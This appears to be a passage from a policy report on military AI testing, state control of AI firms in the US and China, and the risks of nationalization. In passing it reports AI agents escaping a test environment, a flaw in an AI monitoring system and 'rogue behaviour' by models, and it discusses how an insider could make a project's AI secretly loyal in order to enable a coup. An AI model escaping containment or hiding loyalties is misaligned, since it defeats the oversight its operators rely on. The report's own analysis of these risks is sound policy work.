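The Israeli case suggests that fighting can also lower the standard a system has to meet. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, about two weeks into the war the army checked several hundred of the program's names by hand, found that roughly 90 per cent were right, and approved it for wide use. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

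If the officers were right, Israel did test the program. The test was quick and measured the error rate, and the army accepted the result. A rule that only required testing would not have prevented this, because the rule would also need to set a maximum error rate.

### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026 (6 June in some accounts), President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. The requirement partly reverses the position of Hegseth, who had listed testing as a blocker five months earlier.

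The same order tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so readers interpret it differently. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution and attributes it to rogue behaviour by advanced models, the hacking abilities of Mythos and the quarrel with Anthropic. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) treats the order mainly as a push for speed. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), considers the order's promises on civil liberties lip service.

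Klare is right that the duty to test is new for this administration, but the duty is weak. Trump's order set no minimum test length or maximum error rate, and it gave no independent official the power to refuse a model, so agencies could satisfy it with a two-day check. It also left the 30-day target and the Barrier Removal Board in place.

The testing also has narrow aims. It must assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems, all of which matter to the soldiers who use them. Trump wrote elsewhere in the order that AI should help minimise harm to civilians and that its use must follow the law, but he did not include civilian harm in the list of things to test for.

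Much depends on an update to Directive 3000.09, due from the Secretary of War within 90 days, by 3 September, and on standard testing methods, which officials had to submit for review within 120 days, by 3 October. By early December the Pentagon had not announced a new directive. The pressure on approvals continued in November, when Hegseth issued guidance, and then a corrected version, to speed up the buying and fielding of weapons against drones, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

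The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. The draft would write the review of autonomous weapons and criteria for testing them into law, and create a record of failures and near misses. It would also make the shrunken testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, though the office could do little of this without more staff.

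### Whether speed saves lives

One argument for speed is that soldiers or civilians may die while testers try to perfect a tool. Even with known faults, the tool may be better than tired officers working from eight or nine separate screens.

A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Suppose a targeting tool would save ten lives a month and a proper test takes six weeks, so waiting would mean 15 more deaths. Suppose also that the tool might cause an error that kills 150 people, about as many as died at Minab. The test is worth running only if it lowers the chance of that error by more than 10 percentage points. In peacetime the same tool would save almost nobody, so even a small reduction in risk would justify the wait.

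The problem with Hegseth's instruction to judge risks as if at war is that officials would be weighing harms from delay that they do not yet face. The best defense of the instruction is that armies need to start learning before a war does, and that using new models early in peacetime lets them make mistakes when little is at stake. That is a good reason to put new models into exercises and office work quickly, but not to put them into live targeting before anyone has tested them there.

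A second argument is that field use is itself a test, and sometimes the only realistic one, because no laboratory can reproduce an enemy who jams signals and sets traps. In Ukraine, a drone that works on a test range may fail at the front within days.

But using a system tests it only if someone records the results, compares them with an alternative and can stop the system if it fails. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that in 1991 officials and contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons needed one bomb per target. Auditors later found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. The Gulf War showed how well the weapons worked only after independent auditors had examined the evidence. At Minab, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible,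 yet the public was still waiting for the inquiry almost eight months later.

Abou-Elias and Hartung also complain that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how well the AI works. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth did ask for measures of mission impact. But a program that has a large effect on a mission can still target the wrong building, and his measures would not necessarily reveal the error.

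Field testing also puts the risk on people who did not choose it, such as the families in Minab. Volunteers in the Covid vaccine trials knew that they were taking part and could leave.

### Using models and building them

Both memoranda are mainly about using models that companies have already built. Neither tells companies to train more powerful models sooner or to shorten their own safety tests. Hegseth wrote that the pace of commercial innovation was driving the military race, so in his account the armed forces were trying to keep up with the companies.

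A military that adopts an existing model too early may kill the wrong people, but it can then withdraw the model. The damage could spread well beyond one battlefield if a company trains a stronger model too early, because the model may have abilities that nobody understands, including the ability to escape from a test environment. In Gan's model, a common rule helps mostly by slowing the training of stronger models, which the Pentagon's deployment schedule hardly affects.

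In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the 30-day rule to favour suppliers that update their products often, and sees a conflict with the limits that companies place on their models. A developer could win contracts by releasing more often and testing less. This financial incentive is probably small for now, because these companies earn much less from the Pentagon than from other customers. It would grow if a long war made the military one of their largest customers.

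The record of 2026 therefore supports one half of claim 2 much better than the other. The US government pressed its armed forces to deploy frontier models faster than military testers were used to working, and did so in peacetime because it believed it was in a race. No public evidence shows that it made a company rush the development of a new model, or that the board waived a test for any specific frontier model.

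Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials, which must report by 31 January 2027 on how to evaluate, adopt and control advanced AI, including AGI. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee has no staff or budget of its own, and that by the end of June there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the deadline was 1 April.

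## How China steers its AI companies and what a crisis could change

The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government has over its own, but it already uses that power in so many smaller ways that it would gain less from seizing an AI company. Anthropic sued the US government in two courts in 2026 and won in one, and a Chinese AI company could hardly expect to do the same in China. Many people in Washington conclude that Beijing could take over its AI companies whenever it liked, but the Cairo Review calls this belief "partly true and mostly misleading".

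### The controls Beijing already uses

Some of the uses below are official and public. Others are known only from newspapers quoting unnamed people.

| Tool | A use in 2025 or 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model registration | 346 generative AI services on the register by March 2025 | Official figures |
| Security investigations | Inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot, September 2026 | Press reports |
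| Control over chips | Instruction to large companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip, September 2025 | Press reports, unnamed sources |
| Party channels | Meeting between Xi Jinping and the heads of private technology companies, February 2025 | State media |
| Limits on travel | Approval for trips abroad by leading AI staff, 2026 | Press reports, unnamed sources |
| Limits on foreign sales | Reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, 2026 | Official order |

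The travel limits affect frontier AI most directly because they apply to the people who build the models. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had begun telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國?* (2026), which relays the report, notes that this is not a complete travel ban and that nobody outside knows how many families it covers. Beijing had previously applied such limits mainly to managers of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

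Separate exit rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken technology trade rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said only actual cases would show outsiders how widely Beijing applies the exit rules, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

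Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, tried to move out of the Chinese government's reach. After an American investor led a $75 million funding round in 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, moved to Singapore and re-registered its parent company there. Meta then bought it for more than $2 billion. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta had cut Manus off from its internal systems by June, and in August Manus said it would operate independently again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this a rare reversal of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

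The Manus case shows that foreign registration and an American owner may not protect a company that Beijing considers Chinese. It was not a seizure of a frontier developer, because Manus builds on other companies' models. Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance will reportedly need approval to accept American investment, according to InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026).

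In its September inquiry, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude, a model made by their American rival Anthropic, according to press reports relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). The regulator was therefore willing to investigate two of the country's leading developers during a race with the United States, though its suspicion was about where data went, not about dangerous models.

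### Why a seizure could backfire

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing gains control through infrastructure and technical standards as much as through ownership. State-owned companies are building large computing platforms that private developers can use, and a developer that depends on such a platform has to heed the officials who run it. China's current five-year plan also provides for the state to buy computing services and to monitor where computing power goes nationwide.

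Seizure could also drive away key staff, as it could in the United States. China's best AI engineers work for a mix of money, freedom to experiment and standing among researchers abroad. A nationalized company that lost these engineers could fall behind even with the best access to state computers. No Chinese AI company has been seized, so this is an analyst's inference, but government plans that stress pay, mobility and support for private firms suggest that officials share the worry.

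The travel limits weaken this argument somewhat, because researchers who cannot leave China cannot join OpenAI. Beijing therefore has less to fear from an exodus than Washington would. But it cannot force people to have good ideas, and Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious researchers may now go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

Milder steering can also slow a company down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that the attempt failed and delayed the model. If a request about chips can delay a model by months, taking over the whole company could cause a much longer delay.

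Beijing also has less reason to seize an AI developer because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the armed forces can download them without asking. A developer that has published its weights cannot withhold them, which would make a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon harder to start. The government would need control of the company only to get its next model, its staff or its computers. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, so Beijing may not yet think it needs any of these for defence.

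### What Chinese law allows in a war

China's law on wartime requisition favours the government much more than any law Truman had in 1952. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature can order full or partial mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat. It can do so without a declared war, and "unity" would easily cover a crisis over Taiwan. If the threat is direct and urgent, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can start some measures before the standing committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

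Once mobilization begins, local governments can requisition privately owned facilities, equipment, sites and supplies if official reserves are not enough, and owners must comply. The government must return the property after use and compensate owners for direct losses. It can also impose special controls on industries including telecommunications and information networks. Companies assigned military production must carry it out.

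A data centre is plainly a facility, but it is less clear that model weights fit a list written with trucks and warehouses in mind. A Chinese company would still be unlikely to win that argument in wartime. The law also lets the state call up most working-age adults for defence service, but it defines that service as supporting combat, dealing with war damage and keeping order, so it would be an awkward basis for ordering someone to design a better model. The United States had little success with drafting workers who quit their jobs during the Second World War, and AI research is harder to supervise than factory work.

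These powers show what Beijing could do, but how it would use them on an AI company is a matter of inference. The Cairo Review lists five conditions that might lead to harder measures:

- One company becomes indispensable and resists guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, or sanctions threaten access to computing power.
- An American company crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities.
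- Companies rely on foreign computers or capital to a degree that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, according to the article, officials would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory government access, controls on computing power and direct instructions. They would turn to formal seizure only if those measures failed.

This makes claim 1 hard to judge in China. If officials told Moonshot which model to train next and Moonshot couldn't realistically refuse, that would count as a takeover, but there might be no decree, share purchase or court case to reveal it. Outsiders could easily miss a Chinese takeover, or mistake ordinary steering for one because they expected it.

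### Whether safety duties have become stricter

China's main rules for generative AI date from August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator if it offers the model to the Chinese public and the service could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, the company should sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. The test does not measure whether a model can break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

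The government added duties as competition grew. In February 2025 it issued a new national emergency response plan that lists AI safety among the risks officials should guard against. The plan mainly covers how authorities organise their response and sets no tests for developers. That spring, the internet regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content followed in September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state in a single article to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision.

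The Chinese cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 promised a draft of a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. Official guidance published in September 2025 discusses people losing control of AI, but companies do not have to follow it. China has tightened its binding rules on the content AI systems produce for the public, while leaving the risks most central to models of an AI race largely to voluntary measures. None of these changes shows Beijing dropping a safety requirement to catch up.

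Officials might not need to drop a requirement in a crisis, because the 2023 rules already exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. That exemption would cover a model for the armed forces, or one that a developer used only for its own research.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Chinese developers have got around American limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this with a rule that it says brings remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

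Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limit at a total processing performance of 12 million for one data centre or a linked group. A chip's processing performance is roughly its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,824, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips with the same score to train its V3 model in 2024, almost three times as many, and frontier training has grown since.

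Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Its effect depends largely on how many licences BIS grants, and BIS's policy has been changeable. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chip sales to China easier by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

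Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule could push the release into 2027, but it had been in force for only a week, so it is a poor explanation for the original delay.

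A longer interval between releases would increase a company's average lag. Suppose each of a company's models is seven months behind the American frontier at release, and the company falls another month behind each month until its next one. With six months between releases, its average lag is ten months. With a year between releases, the average is 13 months, and the lag just before a new model is 19. The extra three months on average equal about 3.5 points on Epoch's index. China as a whole would lose less ground if other Chinese developers released models in between, and more if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker.

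Shortages can also make engineers more efficient. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The company said GLM-5.4 performed as well as models three or four times that size.

### What Beijing might do if the gap widens

A Chinese slowdown would give developers more time for safety work between releases. Six weeks of testing takes up almost a quarter of a six-month interval but only about an eighth of a year. However, the extra months might not go into testing. The slowdown would be involuntary, testing also needs some of the scarce chips, and a company with one major release a year would lose more by holding it back.

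Beijing seems more likely to concentrate resources. If foreign data centres stop serving Chinese developers, those developers will need more computing power at home, where the state builds much of it and can decide who gets it. The American rule could therefore end their dependence on foreign computers, which is one of the five conditions for harder measures, but bring closer another condition, sanctions that threaten access to computing power. Either way, Beijing would gain influence over its companies without passing a law. It seems much less likely to merge them into a single project, because China's progress has come from several companies trying different methods, and in a single project one mistake could affect all the work.

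Skipping tests would do little to shorten the present delays, which come from a lack of chips and of answers from American models. A developer that skipped six weeks of testing would still have to wait for computing power to train its next model. The temptation to skip tests would be stronger in a war, when a finished model might help the armed forces at once. The laboratory experiments on races gave only slight support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, and nothing documented so far shows Beijing responding recklessly to the new rule.

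Much would depend on what Chinese leaders believed the gap meant. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. If Chinese leaders agree, they can tolerate being behind for some time. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that even a mistaken fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could drive decisions.

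Each government's controls can also look like war preparation to the other. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will override a company's safety commitments when national security is at stake. American analysts often regard Chinese companies as effectively nationalized. Officials who believe the other government can commandeer its AI companies have a reason to tighten control over their own, even if neither government has seized one yet.

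## Would a takeover make AI development safer or more dangerous

People who fear a government takeover of AI usually expect officials to seize a company to speed it up, while some people want a takeover because a state with the final say over a company can also slow it down. The most careful comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. Forethought guesses that merging Western development into one project would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

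Most published arguments are about a single state project, but a takeover would not necessarily produce one. A government could seize one company and leave its rivals alone. The domestic race would then continue, and several of the benefits below would disappear.

### How a single project could help

A single project could delay without a domestic rival overtaking it. Having fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for somebody to build a dangerous system by mistake.

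Forethought replies that teams inside one project might still compete, and that regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also reward safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. The argument about regulation is strong, but the claim that competition rewards safety is weaker, since the Hugging Face break-in did not put off OpenAI's customers.

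A merger would also replace a close rival at home with one abroad that is further behind but more feared. If full precautions take three months, as in the earlier example from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the merger would cut the risk of disaster from 17 per cent (a one-month lead at an enmity of 0.4) to zero (a seven-month lead, even at an enmity of 1). But if the merger delayed work by five months while China kept going, the lead would shrink to two months and the risk would be 33 per cent. On these assumptions, a merger increases the risk if it uses up more than four and a half months of the lead. Forethought expects that pooled computing power would speed up a single project and that bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas would slow it down, but it does not know which effect would be larger.

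A publicly owned project would have no shareholders to please. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially, Schneier and Sanders would split each company into research laboratories and data centres. Researchers would work in national laboratories under congressional oversight, and public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The laboratories would limit training according to its cost and public benefit, instead of building ever larger models to impress investors. This plan is attractive for peacetime, but officials who seized a company in a crisis because they feared defeat would have a deadline of their own, as the British government did at Windscale.

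The risk of theft is a stronger argument for a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their model weights from well-resourced states without government help. Companies also face threats from insiders. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters, according to Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*.

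But the government can help protect a company without taking it over. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat protecting these companies as a national security responsibility. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, writes that the companies are also recruiting from the intelligence agencies, and that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

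A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but foreign spies would try harder to break into them. If three companies each face an independent 10 per cent chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one has its model weights stolen is 27 per cent. A single project would be safer only if its chance of theft were below 27 per cent. Government secrecy does not guarantee protection, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project.

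The last advantage is that a government could halt domestic development more easily if it had fewer developers to coordinate, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. The paper adds that a national project that found its own work too dangerous could switch to designing ways to enforce a halt. Even so, it calls a US national project "reckless and dangerous". It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high both for such a project and for lightly regulated companies. It expects a national project to reduce misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but to increase the risk of war and of a small group gaining lasting power. These ratings are judgements by people who favour an international halt, not calculations.

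The power to pause AI development is useful only if someone is willing to use it. Forethought observes that a government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. Private companies can also pause, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, though neither pause bound its rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a state project is desirable, would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause. Under the same proposal, a board of technical experts would have to approve the training of each new model, and Congress would give the board's decisions legal force. A project with such a board would probably be safer than today's companies, but without one, its safety would depend on the caution of whoever was in charge.

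### How a single project could do harm

A military owner might want abilities that a commercial company would limit, such as finding targets or breaking into networks. A project that began by trying to preserve the American lead could become an attempt to gain overwhelming military superiority, which would require developing the most dangerous systems much faster. On the other hand, an army has good reason to reject a model that disobeys orders. Private companies already sell to armies too, but they can refuse some requests, as Anthropic did, and a government department probably could not.

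Secrecy is a more serious objection. A classified project might never have let in METR and Redwood Research, the outside reviewers who found the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring. Even under partial government control, outsiders are already losing access to information about some safety decisions. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new process for influencing AI development remained confidential.

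Hastings-Woodhouse proposes substitutes for outside review, including internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a channel for worried engineers to complain anonymously through a representative. Managers would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it. One precedent for getting urgent warnings through a secretive bureaucracy is CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

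These substitutes would help with mistakes that leaders want to hear about. They would help much less if the president were the one in a hurry, because everyone who received a warning would work for the president, unlike a court, a newspaper or an independent laboratory.

A takeover might also alarm a rival state. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any American project to build superintelligence. If China can spy on the project, it can copy the results and keep up. If it can't, it may attack before the project is finished, because superintelligence might make China's nuclear deterrent useless. China could try a limited strike or a cyberattack, hoping to avoid nuclear retaliation. Forethought adds that China might merge its own companies or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

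Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the same threat of sabotage could create stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, by hacking or even by bombing data centres. If both governments believe this, the threat might discourage a rush. But it works only if each side can see what the other is building and act before the other gains a decisive advantage, which would be harder if the project were secret.

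Katzke and Futerman's dilemma also applies to a private company if a rival government believes the company is close to superintelligence. Many Chinese analysts already consider the American companies part of a national security project, so a formal takeover might surprise them less than the dilemma suggests. Beijing might believe that a peacetime takeover was meant to slow development, particularly if inspectors could check, but it would be very unlikely to believe this of a takeover during a military crisis.

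Forethought's main objection is that a single project could make a coup at home easier. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems to the public, and few outsiders would have the skill to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders would also work closely with the White House. An insider could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to one person or group while it appeared to serve the country. If the AI was as powerful as its supporters hope, that person or group might be able to carry out a coup.

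A government could reduce this danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such limits would last, because a monopoly could ignore its own rules once it was powerful enough, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses to its competitors. Countries could also share control of the project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a US-led project run by several democracies would be more legitimate than a national one, with security somewhere between a national project's and a company's.

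The best reply is that a private company could become just as dominant, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Forethought recognises this risk but thinks governments could prevent it, for example by making the leading company sell other developers the weights of models somewhat weaker than its best. Its conclusion also depends on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many estimates. Someone who thought such a catastrophe much more likely, and expected a single project to prevent it, could agree with Forethought about power and still prefer centralisation.

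### Whether a seized company would still work

All of these arguments assume that a seized company would keep building leading models. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, doubts this. The author imagines the government applying more and more pressure until it controls a company that has fallen behind.

The weights are the easiest part to take because they are a file that can be copied. But jhallard expects a copied model to lose its place among the leaders within a quarter, which is consistent with the lead having changed about every three months. The government might also dislike how the model behaves. If its developers trained it to refuse certain military requests, it would still refuse them after an outside filter was removed, and somebody would have to retrain it. An order to do that would be hard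 to write, since nobody can specify in advance exactly how a retrained model will behave.

The people who could do the work are free to leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich enough to ignore a pay rise. Much of what they know is not written down. In jhallard's scenario, work slows before people resign. They stop staying late, write more defensive memos and take twice as long to deliver a retrained model. Schneier and Sanders would reduce pay to civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees go elsewhere. That may be fair to taxpayers, but it would make these researchers harder to keep.

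AI researchers who refused a government demand in peacetime might accept the same demand after an attack. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project willingly because they feared a German bomb. The scenario describes a company that is forced to comply, so it is a poor guide to one whose staff agree with the government.

Foreign staff are more exposed to pressure. Anthropic received approval for 219 workers on H-1B visas, a temporary visa for specialists, from fiscal year 2021 to 2026. In October 2026 it warned investors that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its personnel, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). The administration has also proposed ending the 60 days these workers have to find a new job before they must leave the country. That would make it harder for them to resign,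 but researchers who stay only to avoid deportation are unlikely to do their best work.

Security rules could remove foreign researchers even if the government wanted to keep them, because classified work normally requires a clearance. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that companies could keep recruiting abroad if they vetted people according to the risk each posed. But vetting takes time, and a government that had just seized a company would want the work to continue immediately.

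Computers are easier to control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, without formally nationalizing any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this. Cloud providers may also cooperate without an order. Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. The Cairo Review predicts that such companies will become "quasi-regulators" of AI.

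Revenue would be harder to replace. AI companies have signed contracts for computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, on the assumption that investors will keep funding them. A threat of seizure could frighten those investors before the government took anything. Congress could cover the bills. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a per cent of national income in their most expensive years, which would be roughly $150 billion today. But companies also use customers' feedback to train the next model, and government funding could not replace that feedback if the customers left.

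| What the company needs | What the state can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably a copy of the current model, though no court has ruled on this | A model that stays ahead |
| Specialist staff | New managers, clearances and visa conditions | Good ideas, effort or loyalty |
| Cloud computing | Priority use of existing data centres | New capacity at short notice |
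| Model updates | An attempt to retrain the model | A result as good as a rival's |
| Revenue | Taxes to replace it | Customers and investors who stay |

A seizure that ruined one company would not necessarily make the world safer. If the other companies did not slow down too, they would take its customers and best staff, and AI development would not slow.

This obstacle may shrink because AI companies are trying to automate as much of their own research as possible. As jhallard points out, a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would be much more like an ordinary defence contractor. A takeover would therefore become more practical as AI became more capable, and mistakes by the people in control would also do more damage.

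### Four arrangements compared

The table compares how the arrangements would probably work in the United States. The common rule in the table applies only to American companies, and a regulator enforces it.

| Arrangement | Competitors | Motive for speed | Outside scrutiny | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies in competition | Several at home, more abroad | Sales, investors and fear of rivals | Moderate, through courts, the press and invited reviewers | Each company can stop itself but not the others |
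| Private companies under a common rule | The same | The same, but only up to the limit | High, if the regulator publishes its findings | Strong at home, weak abroad without a treaty |
| Partial control | The same, with some in official favour | Sales plus military demand | Lower, because officials keep some decisions secret | Officials can block a release quickly, but have less power over training |
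| One state project | None at home | Fear of foreign rivals and political deadlines | Lowest | Strongest in law, but dependent on its leaders |

A common rule offers the best combination of effects because it removes much of the reward for rushing and leaves several companies able to check each other. But it needs a competent regulator, which the United States does not yet have for frontier AI. Companies could try to agree on limits themselves, but competition law may prevent this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that governments create specific ways for rivals to cooperate on safety while preserving the aims of competition policy.

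Partial control gives officials power quickly, but they may use it to punish disobedience as well as to prevent harm. In October 2026, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). A company facing that threat has a reason to please officials even when doing so doesn't make its models safe.

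The categories also overlap. Forethought suggests that several companies could continue under a central body that had to approve any significantly more capable model. Alternatively, a single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let private companies adapt and sell the results. It believes the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

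That is probably right, and it counts against a takeover in an emergency. President Trump banned Anthropic from federal agencies in an afternoon, but a safety board with binding powers would need an act of Congress, qualified members and time to learn the work. A project that began in the first weeks of a war would probably not have such a board at the start.

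## How to estimate the chance of a takeover or a rush in a new crisis

A wartime project would start without a safety board, and how much that matters depends on how likely such a project is. Published forecasts of the chance of government control over AI companies range from 3 to 75 per cent, largely because the forecasters were predicting different events.

### Forecasts of government control

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the most careful forecast, made at a three-hour workshop in May 2025. Six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy assumed that, by the end of 2035, an American developer had built the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. They estimated the chance that it was "built and acquired via a USG-led project", meaning that the US government (USG) decided when development started and stopped, and got the finished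 model. Their average estimate was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61 per cent.

Only 7 of those 34 percentage points clearly describe a takeover, with 4 for nationalization and 3 for legal compulsion. Participants gave the rest to a consortium of laboratories (14), a single willing contractor (9) and a government laboratory (4), although a consortium could also involve compulsion. The 7 per cent figure may be too low for a crisis. It excludes government seizure of a model that a company has already finished, and five participants thought compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

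The historical rate of government leadership also depends heavily on which cases are used for comparison. The workshop's organisers classified 35 American innovations and found that the government had led 78 per cent of very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting their five groups of cases equally gave a rate of 59 per cent. None of the 35 involved nationalization. The participants discussed these figures but mostly stayed close to their first estimates.

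Three participants thought nationalization unlikely because the political climate was against it. That climate has since changed somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported in June that President Trump expected to discuss a federal "partnership" with AI companies, while his former adviser David Sacks warned against "direct ownership and control". A partnership that pays dividends to the public is still far less drastic than a seizure.

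Public forecasting sites give higher probabilities for more vaguely defined events. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) also counts control of a "project", as does the betting market Kalshi, whose terms appear in PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). The government might meet either definition by taking charge of one classified project while the company's owners kept control of everything else. Kalshi's price also jumped nine percentage points on 18 April 2026, according to Octagon AI, so a single day's figure deserves little weight.

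| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government will "take control of any US AI company or project" before 2029 | November 2025 | 82 | 20% |
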